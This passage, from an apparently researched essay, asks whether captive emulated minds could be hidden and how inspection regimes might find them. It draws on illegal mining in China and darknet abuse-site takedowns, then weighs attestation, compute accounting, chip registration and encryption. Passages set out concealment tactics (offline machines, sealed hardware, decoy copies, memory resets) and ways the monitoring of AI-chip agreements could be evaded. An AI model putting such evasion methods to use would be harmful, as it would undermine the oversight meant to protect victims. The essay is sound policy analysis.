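where H is the number of guesses per second, D is the difficulty the network has set, and t is the average number of seconds between batches. On 27 June 2021 the total bottomed out at 57 EH/s, less than a third of its level before the ban. Daily figures swing by chance, but a fall that large would be hard to explain if most Chinese machines had kept running.

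Some of the machines went abroad. Between April and August 2021, Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose from 8.2% to 18.1%, according to Rauchs. After power shortages that winter, Kazakhstan raised taxes on miners and began cracking down on unregistered ones. Miners had to ship their machines across a border to escape the Chinese ban, whereas the owner of an emulation could send the file and rent hardware abroad.

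### Mining in China since then

The Cambridge centre's public map stops in January 2022. More recent figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China third in the world at the end of 2025, with 14.1% of all mining, or about 145 EH/s.

The two series use different methods, so they do not form a trend, and some of the apparent drop from 21% to 14% may come from the change of method. Luxor's analysts combine pool data with sales of mining machines and the spread of the software that runs on them, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Even with a smaller share, miners in China may now make more guesses per second than they did when mining was legal. Their 46% share before the ban came to about 90 EH/s, if the world total was a little above 194 EH/s.

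Newer machines make more guesses for the same electricity, so power use may not have grown in step with the number of guesses. Kommersant's *Крипта стоит на месте* cites an industry association's figure of 2.3 to 2.7 gigawatts for Russian mining, which had a slightly larger share of the world total than China's. If Chinese machines are about as efficient, they draw a little over two gigawatts. That would power about 1,600 emulations that need 1,000 chips each, or well over a million that need one chip each.

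Some enforcement has continued. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported rumours of police raids in Xinjiang in October 2025. After a further crackdown there in December, China's share of Bitcoin mining fell to 11.7%, according to TheCCPress. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026) gives a spring figure of 12%. Even if raids caused the whole winter drop, they removed only about a seventh of China's mining.

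### How officials looked for miners

Chinese officials have relied mainly on electricity use, internet addresses and informers to find banned cryptocurrency mining. Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for reporting mining in May 2021. In Zhejiang, investigators traced suspicious addresses to public institutions, where people were mining with the state's electricity. Miners responded by splitting up into small, scattered sites and using off-grid power, which power companies do not meter.

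Officials usually punished miners by disconnecting their mines, confiscating their machines or charging them higher electricity prices. The ban treated mining as an industry to close down and did not create a new criminal offence, so miners were more likely to lose their equipment than to go to prison.

The best-known prison sentence is that of Xiao Yi, the former Communist Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, who was given life in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. Among other things, he had supported a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity for several years, and had ordered subordinates to falsify statistics to disguise it. This was mostly before the ban, but it shows that the people who keep the records can hide even an enormous electrical load.

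For the same reason, the survival of mining in China is ambiguous evidence. Some miners have presumably hidden well, while others may operate with the knowledge of a local official who has surplus electricity to sell. The Cambridge and Luxor figures count both, so they show how much mining survived the ban but are much weaker evidence of how hard the machines were to find. A law on emulations could also fail through either concealment or official tolerance, and better detection would help only with concealment.

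### Two websites and their customers

Police find it easier to get resources and public support to close sites that distribute child sexual abuse material. Hardly any official would defend such a site as good for the local economy, so these cases are a better test of how well concealment works.

Welcome to Video was a site on the darknet, a part of the internet that hides the addresses of its users and servers. Jong Woo Son, a young man in South Korea, ran it and sold videos for bitcoin. Kidflix, which opened a few years after police closed his site, let people stream videos as well as download them.

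| | Welcome to Video | Kidflix |
|---|---|---|
| Online | June 2015 to March 2018 | 2021 to March 2025 |
| Videos | More than 250,000 on the seized server | About 91,000 over its lifetime |
| Users | Room for at least a million | About 1.8 million |
| People caught | 337 users arrested | 1,393 suspects identified, 79 of them arrested at first count |
| Children rescued or protected | At least 23 | 39 |

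The Welcome to Video figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *South Korean National and Hundreds of Others Charged Worldwide in the Takedown*, and the site's opening date comes from The Next Web. The Kidflix figures come from a statement by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which the documentation centre CDE Almería reposted.

Agents of the US tax service traced Welcome to Video through its bitcoin payments, all of which appear on a public ledger, although without the payer's name. They followed customers' money to the site's administrator, Son, and then to the server. Son had also mistakenly let some of the site's pages disclose the server's real internet address, which belonged to an account at his home. On 5 March 2018 investigators from three countries arrested him and seized the server.

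Police then used the server's data to find his customers, and shared it with colleagues in 38 countries. The people they caught included a US border agent and a former special agent of Homeland Security Investigations, one of the agencies that had worked on the case.

Investigators also analysed transactions to identify the suspects in the Kidflix case, according to The Hacker News (2025). But users could watch low-quality versions for free and earn credit for better ones by uploading videos or checking their titles, so someone who never spent money there left no payment to trace. Bavarian State Government's *Herrmann und Eisenreich* (2025) confirms that the site accepted uploads as well as cryptocurrency.

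For such people, police need other records. The Council of Europe's *Albania, Germany and others* explains that identifying one suspect in Tirana required orders to internet companies for subscriber or access data. If the companies have already deleted those records, police cannot trace the suspect this way. Bavaria's justice minister complained that German investigators could not follow up tips from the United States about child abuse because providers in Germany no longer stored connection data. He and the interior minister want providers to store it again, though this would mean keeping records on everyone.

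Once police have a suspect's address, hiding the equipment is of limited use. During the Kidflix searches, Bavarian police used dogs trained to sniff out data storage devices. Such a dog could find a hard drive holding a dormant emulation, but only after a judge had authorised a search of the house.

Bavarian police and prosecutors led the Kidflix investigation with Europol's support. The investigation started in 2022, perhaps a year after the site opened, and the site stayed online until March 2025. Europol did not announce the arrest of the site's creator. When the American charges against Son became public, he was serving only 18 months in South Korea, Financial Advisor reported. One of his customers in Washington received 15 years. A South Korean court later refused to extradite Son. An owner of emulations might consider such differences between countries when choosing where to live.

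### What an owner's private use would leave behind

Suppose the owner of a small engineering firm uses two dozen copies of a stolen emulation to do the firm's calculations. His machines, like a Bitcoin miner's, draw power around the clock. How noticeable that is depends on how much hardware an emulation turns out to need.

The miner can also be detected through his internet connection. He earns nothing unless his guesses reach the network, and the Cambridge researchers used these messages to estimate how many miners were left. The engineer can keep his computer offline, carrying the day's drawings out on a memory stick and bringing the next day's problems back the same way. If some of the work needs a connection, his traffic will look like any other firm's.

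His customers also don't need to know what he has. Kidflix had to be easy enough for its 1.8 million users to find, so police could find it too. The engineer's clients buy footbridge designs, so an undercover officer who ordered one would receive only a design with a human engineer's name on it.

The amount of work could give the engineer away. A tax inspector might wonder how three employees produce the output of thirty. But the engineer could answer that he uses ordinary AI software, which is already a believable explanation in many trades. To disprove it, the inspector would have to examine what was running on the machine.

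He may be most likely to be caught through the purchase. If he bought the stolen scan on an illegal market that, like Welcome to Video, had many paying customers, police who later seized its server might find his payment among thousands of others, perhaps years after he thought he was safe. They would find no such payment from a company that secretly kept a backup of an emulation it had to release, or from a technician who copied one at work, because neither would have bought anything.

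An owner who let strangers pay to question or torment a captive would leave more traces. Like the operator of Kidflix, he would have to advertise and take payments, and any of his customers might lead the police to him.

The number of people involved matters in a fairly simple way. If each has an independent chance q of exposing the operation in a given year, and there are k of them, then

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

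Suppose q is one in 10,000. The chance of exposure in a year is then 0.05% with five people and 63% with 10,000 customers, and exposure is close to certain with 100,000. A customer of an illegal site is committing a crime himself, so he has good reason to keep quiet. But an honest employee who realises what the machine in the basement is doing might have a one-in-ten chance of reporting it each year, and five such employees would bring the chance of exposure to 41%. An engineer who wants to stay hidden therefore has more to fear from the person who services his computers than from his clients, and might service them himself.

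The chance of exposure also depends on whether the people who host a machine check what it does. heise online's *Raid against pedocriminal dark web video platforms* describes a later Bavarian operation against two similar sites, with 350,000 users between them. Both ran in data centres in Germany, where their operators could keep them among other people's machines, without a secret building, as long as nobody checked the contents.

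### What caught offenders reveal about the rest

All of this evidence concerns people who were caught. Those who hide best never appear in a press release, so police successes might be no guide to how many others there are.

For mining, the objection is mostly wrong. The network's total computing power is public, and connections to mining pools roughly show how it divides between countries. The 21% that the Cambridge researchers attributed to China in January 2022 therefore represents miners whom officials had not stopped. The estimate may be some way off, but it doesn't depend on anyone having been caught.

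The seized servers offer a more limited answer. Kidflix's records included people whom the police had not identified. Taking the official figures, investigators had put a name to

1,393 / 1,800,000 ≈ 0.08%

of its users, or about one in 1,300. The true rate could be considerably higher, because one person may have opened several accounts and The Hacker News gives the number of registered users as about 190,000. With that figure, the rate would be 0.7%. The investigation was still going on, so it may have risen since. Either way, most users of a site that the police had taken over were still unidentified when they announced their success. About sites that the police have never found, the records reveal nothing.

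Europol had matched most of the suspects with records in its databases, and took this as proof of the bolder conclusion that most such offenders are repeat offenders already known to the authorities. The sceptic has a point here, because people who already have a police file are the easiest to identify and so will be overrepresented among identified suspects.

The capture-recapture formula from the early estimates of forced labour, N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m, makes the problem clearer. Here n₁ is the number of offenders already in Europol's databases, n₂ is the number of suspects (1,393), and m is the number of people on both lists. The formula only works if the searches are independent, but Europol says that it cross-checked its data to help the investigators. The formula therefore can't show that Europol already knew most of the offenders, even though more than half of the suspects were on both lists,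 which puts N at less than twice n₁.

Nobody could make even the Kidflix calculation for emulations that work privately, because they would produce no public total like Bitcoin's and their owner would keep no list of customers. If the police found ten captives in a year, the true number might be ten or ten thousand. Inspecting a random sample of computers could narrow that range, but the police would need the power to search computers whose owners they had no reason to suspect.

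Banned computing that draws about two gigawatts has survived for years in a country with a powerful police force. One site with a great many users stayed online for nearly three years, and another for about four. These operations had weaknesses that a private owner of emulations could avoid, so he would probably be harder to find, provided that his machine was small enough not to attract attention and that nobody who knew about it talked.

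## Proposals for inspecting what computers run

In 2011 a member of an internet forum asked whether anyone could prevent the torture of emulated minds. The member had been reading about players who torment others in online games for fun, and doubted that security could ever be good enough to stop people from doing the same to copies of a mind.

One commenter compared the problem to online gambling. A government could stop it by banning computers, but if it wants to keep the internet, it has to accept "a persistent underworld" and keep arresting and prosecuting people. Another expected emulations to make torture easier but thought education would persuade most people that emulations could suffer. Law and social pressure would then restrain most of the others, as they restrain people who might torture dogs. A critic answered that many people abuse children, partners and prisoners they know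 are conscious, and that someone with an emulation on a desktop computer would have almost no risk of being caught.

Someone else proposed an association against torture. Its members would deal only with one another and submit to surprise inspections of their computers, and the association would expel anyone who mistreated an emulation. It would also use violence to keep outsiders from acquiring the means to make emulations. The person who started the discussion replied that this would work only if most people already opposed such torture, because otherwise membership would be worth little.

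Another critic adapted the association's rules to private homes. Members would accept surprise searches for mistreated children, spouses, elderly relatives and pets, and would forcibly prevent non-members from living with another person or keeping a pet. He did not expect such an association any time soon. When someone suggested that governments already do roughly this, he replied that the police need a reason to suspect a particular household.

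Random searches would also have to cover a great many computers. If one private computer in a million held a captive, officials would need to search about three million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one captive. Searches could still deter owners without finding many captives. In the earlier illustration, one hidden copy earned its owner $20,000 a year and the penalty was equivalent to losing $2 million, so a 1% chance each year of a search certain to find the copy would cancel his expected profit. In a country with 100 million computers, that would mean a million searches a year, nearly all of computers belonging to innocent people.

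The commenter who had mentioned gambling also suggested building emulations that nobody could copy or coerce. Each would control its own experience, so the worst a hostile owner could do would be to delete it. He acknowledged that this would not protect everyone, because cruel people might obtain unprotected minds elsewhere or generate new ones.

The first and most drastic reply proposed a benevolent superintelligence that would act as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Its author saw no alternative.

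In a discussion of emulations and slavery on Hanson's blog, a commenter proposed a milder version, in which a single system could inspect any computer in the world but would otherwise leave people alone. The commenter warned that this would create a single point of failure, since whoever gained control of the system could presumably reach every mind it was meant to protect. A sceptical reader objected that inspecting a computation disturbs it and may leak its secrets, because attackers can steal encryption keys just by measuring how a processor uses its cache. He also thought that Rice's theorem made a general test for illegal programs impossible, and asked what an inspector would do if the owner had encrypted the whole computation.

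### What Rice's theorem rules out

Under Rice's theorem (1953), no method can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to what a program does, not how its code is written. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a software agent will stay within its refund limit.

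A similar argument applies to hidden minds. Suppose an inspector had a perfect test for whether a program would ever run a captive emulation. She could take any program M and build a new one with two instructions:

1. Run M.
2. If M finishes, start the captive emulation.

The new program runs the captive only if M finishes, so she could also use her test to find out whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the perfect test cannot exist.

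This argument is needed because Rice's theorem does not quite cover emulation. The theorem concerns only a program's inputs and outputs, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, an emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal causes, so two programs could give identical outputs although only one was an emulation. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends results of this kind to other observable behaviour, such as the operations a program carries out.

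The impossibility is narrower than the reader of Hanson's blog suggested. It applies to a test that works for every program and covers everything the program might ever do. An inspector usually wants to know what a machine is doing today. If M finished last week and the emulation has been running since, she can look for it in the machine's memory, and no theorem rules out her finding it.

The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all. But a machine with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion states, which is too many to check in practice.

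Recognising a known program is easy by comparison. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of any file, called a hash, and compare it with a list of known hashes. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so an owner could easily evade a list of forbidden programs. A list of permitted programs would be harder to evade, because the machine would refuse to run anything else.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for AI. They accept that nobody can test an arbitrary system for good behaviour, but show that engineers can build an unlimited range of proven systems from a finite set of proven operations. A regulator could likewise permit only programs built in a way it could check, instead of examining whatever people wrote.

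An owner might get around a list of permitted programs by running an emulation inside one of them. Many ordinary programs run other programs that they receive as data, as a web browser does with the code in a web page. The problem is worse if some emulations are free and live lawfully on their own computers, because the software that runs them could also run a captive. The difference lies in the data and in how the computer's owner treats the emulation, so someone would have to ask the emulation whether it is there willingly.

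### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would let an owner hide even the data. He encrypts it and sends it to another computer, which can add and multiply the encrypted numbers but cannot decrypt them. Only he can decrypt the result. In theory, he could run a captive mind on a rented machine, and the company renting it out and any inspector would see only numbers that look random.

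The method is extremely slow at present. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, tested it on Llama3-8B, a small language model. One Nvidia B200 chip took 241 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or pieces of words, and begin its answer, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it took without encryption. Eight chips together still needed 43 seconds. You, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *AscendFHE* that Huawei's Ascend 910B3 chip took more than 13 hours with the same model and prompt length, even after they had cut the time by more than a third. *FHECore* (2026) reports that even simple functions run between 100 and 100,000 times slower.

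If encryption slowed an emulation 12,000 times, as it did the language model, even the smallest plausible emulation would be about as hard to hide as a large data centre. At the coarsest level of detail, an emulation needs as much arithmetic as one H100 chip can do. Making up for the slowdown would take 12,000 chips and nearly 16 megawatts with cooling. An emulation of single neurons would need 12 million chips, most of the computing power that AI companies had worldwide in Epoch AI's earlier count. An owner could instead accept the slowdown and run the coarsest emulation on one chip, but the emulation would then take about 33 years to live through a day.

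Encryption might slow a brain model even more than a language model. The encryption scheme that these researchers use allows only addition, multiplication and moving numbers around within a list. It can't directly check whether a neuron has reached its firing threshold, so the program has to approximate that check with a long formula of sums and products. The scheme also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the computer has to run a slow operation called bootstrapping, which took 14.5 milliseconds on one B200 GPU and 7.5 on eight. Sandberg and Bostrom's single-neuron model uses 1,000 steps to simulate one second, and each step depends on the one before, so the steps can't run in parallel. If every step needed bootstrapping, the bootstrapping alone would take 7.5 seconds for each simulated second on eight B200s.

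Encrypted computing also takes a lot of memory. Llama3-8B's weights, the numbers it learned in training, took up 112 terabytes in the form required. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to just under one terabyte, but they could do so because they encrypted only the user's question, not the weights. An owner who wanted to hide whose brain he was running would also have to encrypt the strengths of its connections, and might not be able to compress them the same way.

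These figures may improve quickly. Jayashankar and colleagues estimate that their system is about 86 times faster than the closest earlier work on the same model. Special chips could help, but the best design they compared was 4.4 times faster than their eight B200s and exists only in simulation. That is far less than the 12,000-fold speedup needed to close the gap. Even then, this kind of encryption would still let a provider see the size of the computation and some of its structure.

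The reader of Hanson's blog also mentioned computations that several parties share without seeing one another's data, and parasitic computing, which tricks other people's machines into doing small parts of the work. Both require constant communication. An earlier system for shared computation took 91 seconds to run a small language model over a local network, according to Jayashankar and colleagues, while one B200 runs the same model unencrypted in 0.005 seconds. Signals take longer over the open internet, so neither method looks suitable for a mind that has to update every millisecond.

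### Sealed machines and signed reports

An owner who wants to hide a captive emulated mind on rented hardware could use confidential computing. In this setup, the processor keeps the customer's program and data encrypted in memory and on the links between chips, with keys that the machine's operator never holds. The chip can still run at close to normal speed because it computes on unencrypted data inside its own protected boundary.

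*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with this protection on and off. The protection slowed well-configured language models by 1–3% and training on eight chips by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection would keep out an attacker. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), a paper by academic researchers, reports a similarly small slowdown of 4–8% on the older H100 chip.

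Most of the slowdown comes from communication rather than arithmetic. Training slows down more because the chips continually exchange encrypted data, and an emulation spread over many chips would have to do the same. It might therefore lose 10% or more of its speed, but that would hardly matter to someone who wanted to hide it. The protection doesn't increase energy use, so it wouldn't show up on an electricity meter. It also disables the tools engineers normally use to observe what a chip is doing, because those tools could leak protected data. A cloud company could therefore host a captive emulation without being able to inspect it.

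The same technology could protect a free emulation. If it rented a sealed machine, the owner could switch the emulation off but not read or alter it, which comes close to what the commenter in 2011 wanted. Someone trustworthy would have to hold the keys. The technology would not protect a person whose scan a thief had copied before it was sealed.

Sealed machines can also produce evidence for outsiders through attestation. When a program starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program she knows before trusting the machine with data. *EnclaveX* (2026), which adds a layer of attestation to a confidential machine, found no loss of speed.

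An inspector could use attestation to confirm that a machine had started an approved program, without reading anything else on it. But the attestation report covers only the software the machine loaded, so it would not show whether a mind running on that software wanted to be there. It also covers only that machine, so an owner could hold a captive on one computer and provide accurate reports about all the others.

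### How a licensing scheme might work

Researchers have developed most of the parts of a licensing scheme while working on ways to check whether countries keep to agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. For emulations, a government could combine some of these methods roughly as follows.

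Under an inspection scheme, every new accelerator would first be registered at the factory, and its owner would report its location and any sale. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that accelerators need.

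Anyone who wanted to run emulations would then need a licence. The licensed machines would run only approved software and prove this through attestation. The owner would also declare each emulation, including how many copies were running and how fast. A sealed hardware counter would record how long each had run.

Officials would next check that the declarations added up, a method known as compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it for data centres. If an owner can account for nearly all the time his chips were in use, too little remains for a forbidden project. In symbols,

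unexplained time = number of chips × hours in the period − declared chip-hours.

A licensed site with 1,000 chips has 8.76 million chip-hours in a year. If the owner's records account for 99% of them, the remaining 87,600 are enough to keep ten chips running all year. Ten chips are far too few to train an advanced AI system, but they could hold ten captive emulations if each needed only one chip. If each needed 1,000, the same records would be good evidence that no undeclared emulation had lived there at normal speed.

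Verifiers of AI agreements could also repeat part of a declared computation on a trusted machine and check whether the result matches. With an emulation, this would mean creating another copy of the person and making her live through the same hours, including any abuse. One of the sceptics in 2011 suspected there was "no torture-free way" to find out whether a piece of code tortured someone. Inspectors could avoid the worst of this by examining stored records, but they would then depend on what the machine had recorded.

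The last step would be a private interview. An inspector would arrive without notice, choose emulations at random, and move each one to a computer she controlled. She would identify herself, let the emulation contact a lawyer, and ask whether it wanted to leave. If it did, she would not send it back. This could work better than Thailand's port inspections, where fishers often had to answer within the skipper's hearing. The owner could not listen in, and the emulation would not have to return to him for its belongings.

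In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest an equivalent of child protective services for digital minds. They think society will need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They also doubt that consent is enough to protect such minds, since someone could engineer it or make huge numbers of copies of one unusually compliant person. If a mind said it consented, an inspector would therefore still need to find out how the owner had obtained that consent.

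### Unregistered chips and uncooperative states

Registration would not cover undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of AI agreements into three tasks: keeping monitored machines within the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail as violations came to need less computing.

Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the data they used to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest is traceable too, but that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for. A million H100s could do enough arithmetic for about 1,000 emulations, even if each emulation simulated individual neurons. Tracking every new chip would stop the number of untraced chips from growing, but it would not locate those already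 missing.

Searching for data centres from outside works only for large sites. A program that looked for them in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The main giveaway is the cooling equipment.

| Size of site | Power | What an observer outside might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building of this size |
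| 1,000 H100s | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning |

These descriptions assume that the owner has not tried to hide the site. They rest mainly on one open-source analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A single chip in a house would still be far below anything the two consider detectable.

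The rules for AI would also exclude small machines by design. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the strictest threshold would apply monitoring only to groups of more than 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly so that inspections do not intrude on smaller users. This limit is sensible for agreements on advanced AI. But if one chip could hold a person, a law against captive emulations would have to cover much smaller systems, and its inspectors would be dealing with ordinary households. Gaming chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out, might also become powerful enough to run an emulation.

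A state that refused to take part could undermine the scheme even for large sites, because owners could rent machines in that country. Other governments could watch the country by satellite, but they would need its permission to fly over it at low altitude and would need help from its power companies to look for unusual electricity use. They could forbid their own citizens to do business with its data centres, though someone willing to hold a captive might also break that law.

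Attestation reports also depend on the chip's manufacturer being trustworthy. A hostile government that controlled a chip factory could have it build chips that signed false reports. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round both chip security and external devices until researchers have made substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews are available now, but nobody knows how effective they would be against a determined government.

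### When the witness has been deceived or reset

Even an inspector who finds a captive emulation may not get the truth from her. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss the conflict between making AI systems safe and treating them decently. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. They do not present her story as a forecast, but her makers use nearly every technique that could keep an interviewer from learning the truth.

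They place Emma in false surroundings and often make her believe that she has escaped into the real world. They give her copies what seem to be chances to report the others for misconduct, then alter those who choose wrongly. They regularly erase her memory and return her to earlier, more productive states. They find that she does office work best when she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday.

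An emulation in Emma's position might sincerely tell an inspector that she had just come back from holiday and enjoyed her job. If she remembered earlier tests, she might think the inspection was another test and say whatever had kept her safe before. Some Thai fishers had a similar reason to distrust their rescuers, because they had been returned to their employer after earlier interviews. A fisher could at least see that he was on a police boat, but an emulation sees only what a computer sends it, so an inspector could not easily prove to her that the inspection was real.

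An inspector might do better by showing the emulation something its owner could not have known, such as a secret it had shared with a friend before the scan. This would work only if the friend was alive and the owner had not already extracted the secret from another copy. She could also keep the emulation on her own computer for weeks, until it had reason to believe that nothing bad would follow from an honest answer. That would be slow and expensive for thousands of interviews.

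Resetting an emulation would erase the memories an inspector wanted to ask about. Before an inspection, an owner could load a copy from before the abuse and claim it had been running all year. A sealed counter of hours worked would help expose this. If it showed 4,000 hours and the emulation remembered 200, the owner would have to explain the difference. He might say the emulation had agreed to forget confidential work, and the emulation would be unable to confirm or deny it. A law could forbid owners to reset an emulation without an independent witness. Prosecutors could then charge an owner over an unwitnessed gap in memory without proving what had happened during it.

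None of these measures would help if inspectors interviewed a copy other than the victim. An owner might keep a contented copy on a licensed machine for inspectors to interview and the victim on an unregistered chip in the next room. The contented copy could pass any interview by answering honestly, since it might not know that the other existed.

### Reading a person's thoughts

If an emulation's answers are unreliable, an inspector could examine its memory directly. Reading a mind from a file would probably take a far better understanding of brains than anyone has now. If it became possible, it would expose the emulated person's hopes, private opinions and everything else they had never told anyone. That would be more intrusive than searching a house, which may turn up a diary but leaves most of the occupant's thoughts unknown.

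Bradley and Saad count this kind of surveillance among ten ways Emma's makers wrong her. The makers monitor her thoughts constantly, usually without her knowledge, to learn how she thinks when she believes nobody is watching. By the end she might well consent if asked, but only because they have reshaped her mind. An inspector who wanted to rescue Emma could not simply rely on her consent either, and might have to read her thoughts to find out whether it was genuine.

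A free emulation would have even more reason to object, because a universal inspection law would give officials access to its mind even if it lived alone on its own computer and harmed nobody. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that regulations may need to restrict harms that take place "entirely within the private thought of AIs", since a sufficiently capable digital mind could create other conscious beings within its own thinking and abuse them there. An emulation that only matched an ordinary human brain presumably could not create a conscious being by imagining one, just as a novelist cannot. The argument for inspection is stronger for much larger minds, or for an emulation that used its spare hardware to run a second person.

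Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a way to inspect a computer without exposing everything on it. A digital mind with full access to the machine would look for crimes, report only whether it had found one, and then delete its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so that both the government and the owner could check what it would do. Attestation could then confirm that the inspector on the machine was the one they had approved.

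One yes-or-no answer reveals very little. It carries at most one bit of information, in the mathematical sense, however much the inspector has read. But the number of distinguishable results doubles with each further question, so

possible results = 2ⁿ

after n questions. Twenty different questions could in principle single out one person among a million. The content of the questions matters as well. A government that could ask every mind whether it was holding a captive could, by changing the program, ask whether it opposed the government. The law would have to fix the question and limit how often officials could put it, and outsiders would have to be able to see every change.

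An inspector capable enough to judge whether someone was suffering might be a person too, so its own treatment would matter. It would come into existence to look at terrible things and lose its memory after each visit. Bradley and Saad object to much the same treatment of Emma, whose makers delete her copies and wipe her memory for their own purposes. A volunteer who understood the job might reasonably accept it, as some police officers agree to watch recordings of child abuse. A simpler program that could not suffer would avoid the problem, although it might be worse at recognising suffering.

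Officials could carry out most inspections in a licensing scheme without reading a mind. They could compare running times with declarations, check software fingerprints and ask emulations questions, which the emulations could refuse to answer. Courts could allow memory searches only when other evidence pointed to abuse, much as they do with searches of private homes. This would protect free emulations, but a captive on an undeclared chip would have to wait for someone outside to become suspicious.

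Bradley and Saad argue that developers should delay creating systems like Emma until they can resolve the ethical problems, rather than risk having to make such choices under pressure. Delaying emulations would give legislators time to decide what an inspector may read before any emulated minds exist. The delay would also be easiest to enforce before anyone has a finished emulation to copy.
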